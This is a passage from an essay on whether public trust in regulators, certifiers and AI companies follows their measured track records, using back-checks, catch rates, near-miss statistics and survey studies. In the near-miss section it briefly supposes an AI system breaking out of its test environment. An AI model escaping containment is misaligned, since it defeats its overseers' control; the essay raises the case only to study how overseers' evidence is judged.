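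Better-timed surveys could separate these explanations, and without some way to do that, my reading of the figures is worth little. A pollster could interview the same people just before and after a change of president, and ask about a technical agency whose staff and rules had not yet changed. Any jump in trust over those few weeks would look like loyalty. If trust changed only after a new policy took effect, and changed among people who knew about the policy, then policy would be the better explanation. Finding out whether people have different goals would require a more precise survey question.

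### A question that could test calibration

None of these polls can show whether the public is too trusting or too suspicious, because none asked for an expectation on the same scale as the record. For an AI regulator, a question that does so could be:

*Suppose that companies commit 100 serious violations of this country's AI safety rules next year. How many of them do you think the regulator will discover?*

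The pollster would name the regulator and give a few examples of a serious violation, using the same definition as the researchers who measure the regulator's record. For a certifier, the pollster would instead ask how many of 100 certified products would fail an independent check. The pollster could also ask how many of the discovered violations the regulator would punish, which concerns integrity more than competence, and whether the respondent thinks the rules are too strict or too lenient.

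This would also help interpret the partisan reversal. If Democrats expected the regulator to find 20 violations and Republicans expected 60, they would disagree about a fact, and researchers could check the record to see who was closer. If both expected 40 but reported different levels of confidence in the regulator, the disagreement would more likely be about goals or loyalty.

Asking people for a number introduces errors of its own. Many people say 50 when they have no idea, so the questionnaire needs a "don't know" option and a question about how sure they are. Some will give an extreme number to praise or insult the government. A small payment for accuracy would discourage that, but only if someone later establishes the right answer. Averages can also hide individual errors. If half the public says 10, the other half says 80 and the true figure is 45, the average is right although everyone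 is wrong by 35. Pollsters should therefore report the typical size of individual errors along with the average.

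## Measuring an overseer's track record

Asking people how many of 100 serious violations a regulator will discover is useful only if someone can find out the true number. Regulators rarely know it, because nobody has a list of the violations they missed. They usually publish inspection totals and fines, which are easier to count but weaker evidence of how well they protect people.

*Listening • Learning • Leading* (2015), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, sorts measures of regulators into three kinds: those that describe the regulator and its actions, those that describe conditions in the world, and those that estimate how far the regulator caused those conditions to change. Coglianese wrote it for the Alberta Energy Regulator in Canada, which wanted to know what makes a regulator excellent. The OECD had already published a similar framework, with Coglianese as a contributing expert.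 That framework splits the work of regulating into inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014).

Separating an overseer's accuracy from its other activity helps when comparing its track record with public trust. Promises also need their own row, because some overseers, including AI companies, have few legal duties but many published commitments.

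| Measure | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Inspections, fines, tests run | Whether the inspections were any good |
| Accuracy | Share of violations caught, share of certified products that are unsafe | Dangers that the standard does not cover |
| Outcomes | Injuries, deaths, recalls | How many there would have been without the overseer |
| Promises kept | Reports published on time, tests run as pledged | Whether the promises were worth making |

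Some events fit more than one row. A recall means that a dangerous product reached the shops, but also that somebody noticed and acted.

### Activity and detected violations

Activity counts are of some use, since an agency that made no inspections can't have caught any violations by inspecting. But even simple totals are hard to compare over time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a standard definition of an on-site inspection in April 2020, so its *Identified Limitations with Analyzing and Interpreting Annual Results Data and Charts* advises caution in comparing later counts with earlier ones. The same page warns that checks differ widely in the work they take, and that adding up quantities of different pollutants does not reliably measure risk. *Cultural and Institutional Barriers to Smarter Regulation*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that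 levels of enforcement activity provide "little or no information" about whether regulations work. That seems slightly too strong, because a sudden collapse in inspections would still be a warning.

The number of violations a regulator detects depends on how many violations firms commit and what share of them inspectors catch. Suppose a regulator finds 40 violations one year and 60 the next. Firms may have committed 100 violations the first year and 150 the second, with inspectors catching 40% both times. Or firms may have committed 100 each year, while inspectors improved from catching 40% to catching 60%. The published counts would be the same in both cases, but the public should trust the regulator more in the second.

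Regulators tend to prefer the second reading. In WNPR's *Our inspections are finding more violations*, Macky McCleary, then a deputy commissioner at Connecticut's environment department, described a rise in citations as "more bang for the buck." The Connecticut Council on Environmental Quality later reported that inspections were about 30% below their ten-year average, while the ratio of enforcement actions to inspections had risen since 2010. By fiscal 2019, about 45% of inspections led to enforcement action.

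The share of inspections that find violations could rise because inspectors improved or because firms' compliance got worse. It could also rise if the regulator stopped visiting firms with clean records, in which case it might catch fewer violators overall. For instance, 1,000 visits that find violations 30% of the time catch 300 violators, while 700 visits at 40% catch 280.

Inspection results also depend on who does the inspecting. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. The estimate accounts for differences in strictness between inspectors, and Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention the first time. An agency that rotated its inspectors more often could therefore report more violations even if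 restaurants were no dirtier.

An agency can make its counts easier to interpret by choosing some visits at random every year and using the same checklist for them. This removes the effect of targeting, but removing the effect of better or worse inspectors requires someone to check their work.

### What a pass is worth

Certifiers also make errors that do not show up in their own totals. Suppose that 1,000 products apply for a safety certificate and 200 of them are unsafe. The certifier catches half of the unsafe ones and raises no false alarms, so it refuses 100 products and certifies 900. Of those 900, 100 are unsafe, a false-pass rate of about 11%. In general, if there are no false alarms, a share *b* of products is unsafe, and the certifier catches a share *c* of those, the false-pass rate is *b*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *bc*).

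The certificate is useful here because it cuts a buyer's risk from 20% to 11%, but the remaining risk is far too high for a buyer to assume that certified means safe.

A certifier that catches 50% of unsafe products can have a false-pass rate of 11%, meaning that 11% of the products it passes are unsafe. Buyers need the false-pass rate, but it is a poor way to compare certifiers because it depends heavily on how many of the products submitted are unsafe. It can make a useless certifier look better than a good one. A certifier that catches nothing has a false-pass rate of 2% in an industry where 2% of products are unsafe, while one that catches 90% of unsafe products has a rate of 9% in an industry where half are unsafe. Anyone testing whether people trust better certifiers more should therefore compare catch rates, or compare certifiers that deal with similar products.

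An overseer's track record should also include wrong refusals. A certifier could avoid all false passes by refusing every product, but the public would then lose the safe ones too.

### Back-checks

In practice, the true number of unsafe products is unknown. The most direct way to estimate it is a *back-check*, an independent repeat inspection of a sample. Suppose that inspectors re-examine 60 certified items, chosen at random, and 6 fail. The estimated false-pass rate is 10%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 21%. If they re-examined 600 items and 60 failed, the interval would narrow to roughly 8% to 13%.

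A back-check can also give the catch rate if the certifier publishes its refusals. Suppose it refused 100 products and certified 900. A false-pass rate of 10% means that about 90 of the certified products were unsafe. If every refusal was correct, the certifier caught 100 of 190 unsafe products, or 53%. The catch rate is the figure to compare with the public's expectation, but this estimate is very rough because the sample is small. The interval of 4% to 21% for the false-pass rate gives a catch rate between about 35% and 74%.

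The certifier must not know in advance which items will be rechecked, or it will take more care over those. The second inspectors make mistakes too. If they find only 80% of the faults, the 6 failures they report probably mean there were 7 or 8. Researchers used these back-checks to measure environmental auditors' errors in an experiment in Gujarat, India, and American hospital regulators have used them routinely.

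The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. A hospital can qualify for Medicare by satisfying a private accreditor, and state inspectors then revisit a sample of accredited facilities. Plunkett notes in *2020 Report to Congress* that the inspectors should visit within 60 days of the accreditor. The delay matters because a fault that arose after the accreditor's visit is not the accreditor's mistake. The regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, therefore count only deficiencies that were probably present at the accreditor's visit.

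In one worked example, state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of those 60, so it missed 38. Dividing the 38 misses by all 200 facilities gives a "rate of disparity" of 19%, while dividing them by the 60 deficient facilities gives a miss rate of 63%. An accreditor would presumably rather publish the first figure. A survey researcher who asked people about one rate and compared their answers with the other would get a meaningless result.

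Actual disparity rates have been much higher than in the example. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR), an advocacy group, cited CMS data that put them at 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. Plunkett reported that the missed problems were mostly in the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. Infection control might slip within weeks, but a building's fire safety usually doesn't, so the delay probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

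Back-checks are easy to postpone. CMS suspended them for acute-care providers in fiscal 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it published its report on that year in August 2025 (CMS, *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)*, 2025). CMS has also tried having observers score the accreditor's inspectors at work, with no second inspection. It ran 30 of these observations in fiscal 2019, paused them, and resumed a revised version in fiscal 2024. Observation removes the delay between visits. But inspectors will probably be most careful when they know they are being scored, so the method is better at measuring what they can do than what they normally do.

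### Outcomes and the missing comparison

An overseer can inspect accurately and still protect nobody if it inspects the wrong things. Coglianese (2023), in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, therefore holds that the best indicators will almost always measure the problem a regulation was meant to solve, such as injuries or pollution. But injuries also fall when factories close and rise when factories hire inexperienced workers, so they don't measure the regulator's effect alone.

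An overseer's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. *Decision Making for the Environment* (National Academies, 2005) similarly defines a program's causal effect as the change that would not have occurred "but for the program." Suppose injuries in a region fall from 1,000 to 900 a year after it sets up an inspectorate, while in a similar region without one they fall from 1,000 to 850. The inspectorate can truthfully announce a 10% fall, but the comparison gives no sign that it helped.

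Random assignment makes the comparison much stronger, and California's workplace safety inspections came close to providing it. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) reported in congressional testimony that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment or firm survival.

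This is good evidence that the inspections worked, and it probably understates what the inspectorate achieves. Firms in the comparison group knew they might be inspected next, and some may have fixed hazards for that reason. The study measures only the effect of being inspected, so it doesn't count any improvements prompted by the threat of inspection.

Few overseers can run a randomized experiment. When they can't, an essay in The Regulatory Review recommends statistical comparisons, or matched case studies if there is too little data for statistics. Voluntary schemes are especially hard to evaluate because, as Coglianese points out, the firms that volunteer may be the ones that already intended to behave well, so their better results do not show that the scheme improved anything. The same would apply to AI companies that sign a voluntary safety code.

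Overseers' records can also be hard to compare across jurisdictions. Coglianese describes a 2012 review of pipeline safety in which the reviewers abandoned a planned comparison of Alberta with other jurisdictions because each had different rules about which leaks a company had to report.

### Years without a disaster

Some overseers exist mainly to prevent catastrophes, and for them the outcome record may consist entirely of zeros. Suppose that an AI regulator has operated for five years without a catastrophe. Let *q* be the annual probability of one. If that probability is the same every year, and one year's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of five clean years is (1 − *q*)⁵. To find the highest *q* that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

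(1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five clean years alone therefore cannot rule out an annual probability as high as about 45%, though the actual risk may be much lower. To bring that upper limit down to 1% a year, the regulator would need 299 clean years, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no higher than 0.05.

A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper limit after *n* clean trials at about 3/*n*. It gives 1% for 300 years, which is almost exactly right, but 60% for five years, which is much too high. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends it only for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a formula that allows confidence levels other than 95%. At 50% confidence, the limit after five clean years is about 13%.

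A short clean record also does little to distinguish a good overseer from a bad one. If a regulator keeps the annual risk at 1%, it has a 95% chance of five clean years. If it lets the risk rise to 10%, it still has a 59% chance. Five clean years are therefore only slight evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 10%.

Counting each laboratory's record separately gives a tighter limit on the risk to someone who lives near one laboratory, but not on the risk to a public that any of them could harm. If the regulator oversees 60 independent laboratories, five years give 300 clean laboratory-years, which limits the risk at each laboratory to about 1% a year. With 60 laboratories at 1% each, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of them is again about 45% a year.

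The assumptions are doubtful for AI. AI systems change every year, so a clean record with last year's models is weaker evidence about next year's. Years also may not be independent, because one undiscovered flaw can persist through several of them.

This assumes that people would know if a failure had happened. A plant explosion is hard to miss, but a biased lending model or a stolen copy of an AI system may go unnoticed for years, and drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that nobody reports. If only half of all failures come to light, a five-year record with no known failures is compatible with an annual failure probability of about 90%. *Missing data as data* points out that having no reported burglaries means much more when 99% of the population has answered than when 10% has. An overseer that cites a clean record should therefore explain how it would have found out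 about a failure.

### Near misses

Catastrophes are rare, so near misses are valuable evidence. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance played a role in averting failure. Suppose that the regulator with five clean years also recorded ten near misses, and that engineers judge each to have had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that all ten would end well was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At two near misses a year, the annual risk is about 19%, a far more useful estimate than "somewhere below 45%." But this estimate depends on the engineers' judgment of 10%, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

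Dillon and Tinsley argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterward, even though the calculated risk has not fallen. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could isolate its effect on people's decisions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied the same question for hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). In a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), they report that people who interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate later danger and take more risks.

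Near misses can mislead the public as well as managers. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment and does no damage, the overseer can present the event as proof that the safeguards held. Sometimes that will be true, but checking it requires finding out which safeguard stopped the system and whether it would do so again. If the system did no damage only because it happened to lack a password, trust should fall.

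Like violation totals, near-miss totals are hard to interpret because a rise may mean more danger or more honest reporting. An overseer that punishes staff for reporting will soon appear to have an excellent record because staff will report fewer incidents.

### Promises, self-grading and targets

If trusting an overseer means believing that it will meet its commitments, as Hawley's theory holds, then an obvious check is whether it has met its past ones. Suppose an AI company made 20 safety promises, of which it kept 12, broke 3, and worded 5 too vaguely for anyone to tell. It kept 80% of the promises that could be tested and 60% of the total. Reporting both figures prevents the company from improving its score by being vague. Researchers should also save each promise's original wording and date, in case the company later edits it, and decide beforehand what would count as breaking it. The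 percentage of promises kept doesn't show how important each promise was. A company would score 92% if it published eleven promised reports on time but skipped the one promised test that would have delayed a launch.

Overseers that grade themselves can choose which failures count as serious, which denominator to use and when to publish, all in their own favor and without falsifying anything. Coglianese accepts that a regulator's leaders can pick the measures they need to run the organization, but he thinks outsiders have to help choose the measures meant to hold it accountable to the public.

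He also suggests measuring a regulator's integrity indirectly, by surveying how people perceive it. These surveys may help an agency find problems, but they measure opinion and can't substitute for the agency's record.

Measures also tend to lose value once someone's budget or job depends on them. An agency can meet an inspection quota with short visits to easy sites. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whom Coglianese quotes, warned that performance indicators risk "the more measurable driving out the more important." Another of Coglianese's contributors, Donald Moynihan, advises against attaching strong incentives to goals that managers can measure only imperfectly.

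Hospital accreditation may soon provide a test. CMS proposed using disparity rates as performance measures and requiring accreditors with unacceptable scores to submit public correction plans (Federal Register, 2024). It published its final rule on June 16, 2026, and the rule takes effect a year later, according to the US Government Accountability Office's notice *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). The rule updates the system of back-checks and addresses accreditors' conflicts of interest. An accreditor can lower its disparity rate by inspecting more carefully, as intended, or by citing every doubtful case so that state inspectors have nothing left to add. Counting wrong citations as well as missed deficiencies would discourage the second method.

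### What an overseer would have to publish

Outsiders can't judge a record from an annual total of inspections. At a minimum, they would need the overseer to publish:

- the job it accepts, its definition of a serious failure, and the date of any change to either
- how many firms, products or AI systems it is responsible for, how many it examined, and how it chose them, with random checks listed separately
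- how many it passed and refused, and what it did about the violations it found
- the size and results of independent back-checks, who did them, how they drew the sample, and how long after the first inspection
- known failures and near misses, including those that journalists, whistleblowers or courts discovered first
- its dated promises, in their original wording, and what became of each

An outsider can estimate the catch rate from the third and fourth items. The fifth partially checks that estimate, because a regulator that claims to catch 90% of violations should not keep learning about them from newspapers. Estimating the overseer's effect on injuries or other harms would also require comparable data on firms or places it doesn't oversee, which it usually can't supply on its own.

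Most of the list consists of totals and completed checks, so publishing it would not expose trade secrets or help firms predict inspections. Overseers can reasonably object to publishing some of the other items on those grounds. If a security flaw has to stay secret, the overseer can report that a serious failure occurred and give the details to an independent reviewer.

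## Testing whether trust follows the record

Suppose researchers have asked the public how many of 100 serious violations each of six overseers will catch, and have used back-checks to find how many each actually catches. The numbers here are invented.

| Overseer | Expected catches | Actual catches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 65 | 30 | +35 |
| C | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| D | 40 | 50 | −10 |
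| E | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| F | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| **Average** | **50** | **40** | **+10** |

The public is nearly right about C and F and badly wrong about B. Whether it is right *overall* depends on the statistic.

### The gap between expected and actual performance

The average gap is 10 points, so people trust these overseers too much on the whole. But the errors for A and D cancel out in that average. If we ignore the signs, the typical error is about 13 points.

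*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for people working with AI systems, computes the same kind of gap and adds a threshold. A gap within the threshold counts as good calibration, and a larger one counts as over-trust or under-trust. With a threshold of 10 points, the public over-trusts B and E and is well calibrated on the other four. With a threshold of 5, it also over-trusts A and under-trusts D. *CRiDiT* recommends lower thresholds where the risks are higher. This is reasonable, but only if the catch rate is estimated precisely enough. If the back-checks covered only 100 violations, the estimate could easily be off by 9 or 10 points, which makes a threshold of 5 useless.

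### Correlation across institutions

The correlation measures whether people expect more from the overseers that perform better. It multiplies each overseer's difference from the average expectation by its difference from the average performance, adds up the products, and divides the total by a scaling factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here the products add up to 900 and the scaling factor is 1,450, so the correlation is 0.62.

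The correlation tests discrimination only, and it would still be 0.62 if people expected 30 more catches from every overseer.

The correlation is 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.95. The public might be excellent at telling these kinds of overseers apart, or it might tend to trust the worse ones more. Removing a single overseer changes the result a lot, with the correlation rising to 0.86 without B and falling to 0.43 without A.

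Surveying ten thousand people would make the "expected" column very precise, but the table would still have only six rows. To distinguish a correlation of 0.62 from zero, researchers would need at least 11 overseers. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need at least 44.

A correlation between trust and performance across AI overseers will almost always be inconclusive, because a country may have one AI regulator and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Publishing the correlation without its confidence interval is likely to mislead people. Researchers would do better to measure the gap between expected and actual catch rates for each overseer separately, which works even if there is only one. Suppose overseer B caught 30 of a sample of 100 known violations. Its true catch rate is then probably between 21% and 40%. People expect 65%, so they over-trust B by at least about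 25 points.

Researchers can also get more data by asking about several of an overseer's jobs, or by repeating the survey every year. But five annual figures for one company are less informative than figures for five companies, since whatever is peculiar about that one company affects all five of its figures.

### Separating good judgment from a readiness to trust

Many surveys ask only whether people trust an overseer, without asking for a number. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people or medical tests pick out a signal from noise, can still help. Researchers first classify overseers as good or bad by their records. Let *H* be the share of good overseers that people trust and *F* the share of bad ones that they trust. Then

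*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The *sensitivity*, *d′*, measures how well people tell good overseers from bad, with 0 meaning that they can't. The *criterion*, *c*, measures their general reluctance to trust. It is negative for people who trust readily and positive for people who don't.

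It is worth measuring how much people trust regulators separately from whether that trust follows the regulators' records. Suppose a frightening news story in one country makes people more suspicious of all regulators, while the government in another country publishes clear inspection results.

| | Good overseers trusted | Bad overseers trusted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, in both countries | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
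| After the frightening story | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| After the inspection results | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 0.12 |

Trust in bad overseers falls to 22% in both countries, but only the inspection results improve people's judgment. A researcher who looked only at bad overseers would think the frightening story had worked just as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about testing whether people catch errors in AI-assisted work. If a test scores only the errors people catch, it rewards them for being suspicious.

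There is some evidence that warnings have this effect, but it comes from language models judging misinformation, and people may respond differently. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that most interventions changed the models' general skepticism more than their ability to tell true from false. Even an unrelated message made one Llama model more skeptical without noticeably improving its judgment. But some interventions, including fact-checked examples, did help another model tell true from false.

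The best criterion depends on how common bad overseers are and how much harm each kind of error does, so a high or low one isn't necessarily a mistake. If one overseer in five is bad, and trusting a bad overseer does four times as much harm as distrusting a good one, the two considerations cancel out and people should favor neither trust nor distrust. If trusting a bad AI overseer could lead to a catastrophe, a public that is reluctant to trust may be judging sensibly.

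Signal detection works poorly with six overseers. An overseer counts as good here if it catches at least 50% of violations, and as trusted if people expect it to. The public then trusts two of the three good overseers and one of the three bad ones, and *d′* is 0.86. If the standard for a good overseer rises to 55%, D becomes a bad one, the public trusts every good overseer, and *d′* is infinite. The usual correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total, gives 0.64 under the first standard and 1.49 under the second, so reclassifying one overseer more than doubles the result. The method is better suited to hundreds of restaurants or hospitals.

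### Before and after a failure

When there are few overseers, researchers can measure trust in one of them before and after a failure. Suppose that 70% of people trust an elevator inspectorate before a fatal accident and 55% do afterward. Over the same months, trust in an unrelated agency falls from 66% to 60%. Subtracting that 6-point drop removes the effect of any general loss of faith in government. If trust in the two would otherwise have moved together, the accident accounts for about 9 of the 15 points the inspectorate lost.

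Deciding how far trust *should* have fallen is harder. Every inspectorate misses some faults, so a fatal accident doesn't show that an inspectorate has gotten worse. If journalists discover that inspectors have been forging their records for ten years, trust ought to collapse, even though performance didn't change in the year of the discovery. Researchers therefore have to compare the fall in trust with what people learned, as well as with any change in the catch rate.

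Trust may also respond more to failures than to successes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Paul Slovic's principle that people build trust slowly and lose it fast, and a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which robots' failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as their successes raised it. If this holds for institutions, a study of a scandal will overstate how much the public would respond to an improvement.

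Trust can reasonably fall more after a miss than it rises after a catch. Suppose a good overseer misses 1% of violations and a bad one misses 10%. The bad overseer is ten times as likely to miss a given violation, but the good one is only 1.1 times as likely to catch it. People who react strongly to a miss and only slightly to a catch are therefore weighing the evidence about right, provided they hear about both.

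### Changing the record and measuring again

An experiment would show more directly whether trustworthiness causes trust. Jacovi and colleagues suggest handicapping an AI model, or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust before and after. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

A version for overseers could use a country with 40 regional inspectorates:

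1. Ask people in each region how many of 100 violations their inspectorate will catch, and use back-checks to estimate how many it does catch.
2. Choose 20 inspectorates at random and give them more staff and better training, without changing their publicity.
3. Repeat the back-checks to confirm that performance improved, wait long enough for word to get around, and repeat the survey.

If the catch rate rises by 20 points more in the chosen regions than in the others, and expectations rise by 5 points more, responsiveness is 0.25. The experiment should only improve inspectorates, since people could die if the government deliberately made elevator inspections worse. A government that already plans a reform could run the experiment cheaply by choosing at random which regions get it first. This design doesn't work for a single national AI regulator, though it might work for some of its regional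 or sectoral teams.

Survey experiments are cheaper still, because they vary only a description of the record. For example, half the respondents might read that a regulator caught 80 of 100 violations, while the other half read that it caught 40. Random assignment makes the groups similar in party, age and other traits, so a difference in trust can be attributed to the description. Gao and Sun used this kind of design with 824 Chinese citizens in *Examining the Impact of Relative Performance Information on Citizen Satisfaction*. They varied information on how local air pollution and traffic congestion compared with the past and with other places, and measured satisfaction.

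A described record is a much weaker manipulation than a real one. In a real case, someone has to notice that the regulator has improved and report it, and people who are busy with other things have to believe the report. The survey skips these steps by giving respondents the number. It can show that people would respond to the record if they knew it, but their trust may still have nothing to do with the record in practice.

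Research on corrupt politicians suggests that survey experiments can greatly overstate how people respond to a bad record. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), a meta-analysis, found that information about corruption reduced candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but did not reduce it in field experiments with real elections. Survey respondents may say they would punish corruption because it is the respectable answer and a hypothetical vote has no consequences. Some voters in the field experiments may never have received or read the leaflets, so the true effect of informing voters may be above zero, but 32 points is a poor guide to real elections.

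Survey respondents who adjust their trust to match an invented record may not be showing good judgment, because people who believe whatever a researcher writes about a regulator might also believe whatever the regulator writes about itself. A better survey experiment would attribute the same figure to an independent back-check for some respondents and to the regulator's press office for others. Respondents with good judgment should give the figure less weight when it comes from the press office.

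### Roads in Indonesia

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) comes unusually close to the ideal comparison. Olken studied 477 villages in Java that were building small roads of rock, sand and gravel with government money. The roads cost about $8,800 each, and a village committee bought the materials and hired the workers. Villagers relied on the committees to spend the money honestly, though the committees were not overseers in the usual sense.

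Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. His team surveyed local prices and wages, and built four test roads to measure how much material is normally lost. They compared each road's estimated cost with the spending the village had reported. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of the reported spending was missing. Separately, 3,691 villagers answered a question about how likely corruption was in the project.

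Villagers reported more corruption where more money was missing, once Olken adjusted for general suspicion by accounting for how corrupt they thought the president was. They could also distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally. But the relationship between missing money and reported corruption was very weak. If 10% more money was missing than average, the probability that a villager reported any corruption rose from about 36.0% to 36.3%. A 10% increase in a villager's schooling was associated with a change more than twice as large. Error in measuring the roads doesn't seem to explain the weak relationship, because Olken's correction for it barely changed the result.

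The villagers noticed inflated prices but not inflated quantities, probably because many of them knew what sand costs but nobody could see how much of it was under a road. Officials seem to have known this, since nearly all of the missing money was in inflated quantities. An overseer that wants to look good can similarly cut corners where the public can't see, and most testing of AI systems happens out of public view.

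The roads were also part of a randomized experiment, so Olken could do something like Jacovi and colleagues' procedure with real conduct. Olken (2007) reported in *Monitoring Corruption* that raising the share of projects checked by government auditors from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Villagers' perceptions of corruption barely improved. Perceptions got somewhat worse in villages where organizers handed out hundreds of invitations to oversight meetings, or invitations with anonymous comment forms, although neither measure had much effect on the missing money. If Olken had relied on perceptions, he would have missed the benefit of the audits and might have concluded that the meetings increased corruption.

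The survey took place as construction was finishing, so villagers had little time to learn about the change. Their views might have caught up after a few more audited projects. But if people living beside a road can't tell that its builders have become more honest, it would be surprising if the public could tell that an AI company had improved its safety tests.

### Trust in government in open and closed societies

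Pippa Norris, a Harvard political scientist who helped develop the fourfold scheme of credulous, cynical and skeptical judgments, tested it on a much larger scale. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) used surveys from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021. She combined people's confidence in their government, parliament, parties and civil service into a trust score for each society, then compared the scores with a World Bank index of good governance and a liberal democracy index from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). She also used a V-Dem measure of free expression to divide the societies into open and closed.

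| Correlation with trust in government | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Good governance index | 0.56 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Regulatory quality | 0.51 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, people trust better governments more. In closed ones, trust is not clearly related to the quality of government, and people say they trust the regime more the less democratic it is. With this many societies, the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the good governance index, calculated as it was for the six overseers, is about 0.31 to 0.74 in open societies and −0.46 to 0.20 in closed ones.

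Norris favors an explanation based on information, in which a free press reports both good and bad government while state propaganda reports only the good. But she acknowledges that people in some closed societies may sincerely value order and growth over democracy, or may be afraid to criticize the government to an interviewer. She cites list experiments in which direct questions greatly inflated support for leaders in repressive countries. Fear alone could produce the −0.64. If 40% of people trusted the government in every closed society, and fear added 10 points in the mildest and 40 in the harshest, stated trust would rise with repression even if nobody believed any propaganda. The closed-society results therefore can't show how much of the trust is credulous.

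In 2023, a reviewer of Norris's book *In Praise of Skepticism* objected to calling people "credulous" when they accept the only information they can get. The reviewer also thought that simply dividing societies into open and closed discards too much information, since it groups Denmark with Bolivia and Croatia with China. The working paper classes Croatia as an open society, so a country's classification can depend on where the line is drawn.

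Fear is less likely to distort the 0.56 correlation in open societies, but wealth may be a bigger problem. The correlations do not adjust for other differences between countries. Rich countries tend to have better-rated governments, and Norris found in her individual-level data that people in open societies were more trusting if they felt financially secure. Norwegians, for example, may trust their government because it is honest, because they are financially secure, or for both reasons.

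The measure of government quality is also partly opinion, because the World Bank index draws on expert ratings and, as Olken points out, relies on perceptions of corruption. So Norris is comparing public opinion with expert opinion. If both groups read the same newspapers, they could agree and both be wrong. The 0.56 is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, because the index and the trust score have no common scale.

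The oddest result appears when Norris divides the societies by education. She expected less educated populations to judge governments less accurately. The correlation between trust and good governance is 0.78 in the 31 more educated open societies and −0.95 in the nine less educated ones. Norris takes this as support for her theory, but a public that lacked the information or skill to judge its government should produce a correlation near zero. A correlation of −0.95 means that trust was almost always lower where government was better. With only nine societies, a few mistrustful countries with fairly good governments and a few trusting ones with bad governments could produce this correlation, and Norris notes elsewhere that Latin American publics tend to be mistrustful and Southeast Asian ones trusting.

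There may also be a mistake in the data. The number of open societies drops from 43 to 40 in this analysis, while the number of closed ones rises from 35 to 36. The nine less educated open societies are listed with 41,169 respondents and the other 31 with only 22,965, which looks as if someone swapped the labels. The main contrast between open and closed societies doesn't depend on this analysis, but the claim about education does and needs to be replicated.

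### What many studies find together

Meta-analyses combine results from many places and agencies, so one unusual group of countries has less effect on the findings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Government Performance—Trust Link* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2021) pooled 72 studies and found that better performance was associated with more trust. The link held whether researchers measured performance with records or with opinions, and for specific agencies as well as whole governments. It was stronger for local government, for studies that measured performance by outputs, and in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power.

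It matters that the link holds for records, because opinion data can create a false one. A person in a good mood may rate an agency as both competent and trustworthy. *Subjective organizational performance and measurement error* compared administrators' ratings of their organizations with archival records and concluded that up to half of statistical tests could give spurious results because of this kind of shared bias.

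However, Hsu and Lu (2024), in *Do citizen perceptual measures align with archival performance measures*, combined 362 estimates from 36 studies and found that citizens' ratings of government performance were only weakly correlated with recorded performance. The two meta-analyses are compatible because a link can be real but small. If an agency's record correlates at 0.2 with people's impression of it, and that impression correlates at 0.6 with trust, then the record and trust will correlate at only 0.12, assuming the record affects trust only through the impression. AI overseers are mostly national or international bodies doing technical work, so the link may well be weaker for them than for a town council that repairs the streets.

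### Partisanship, news and reverse causation

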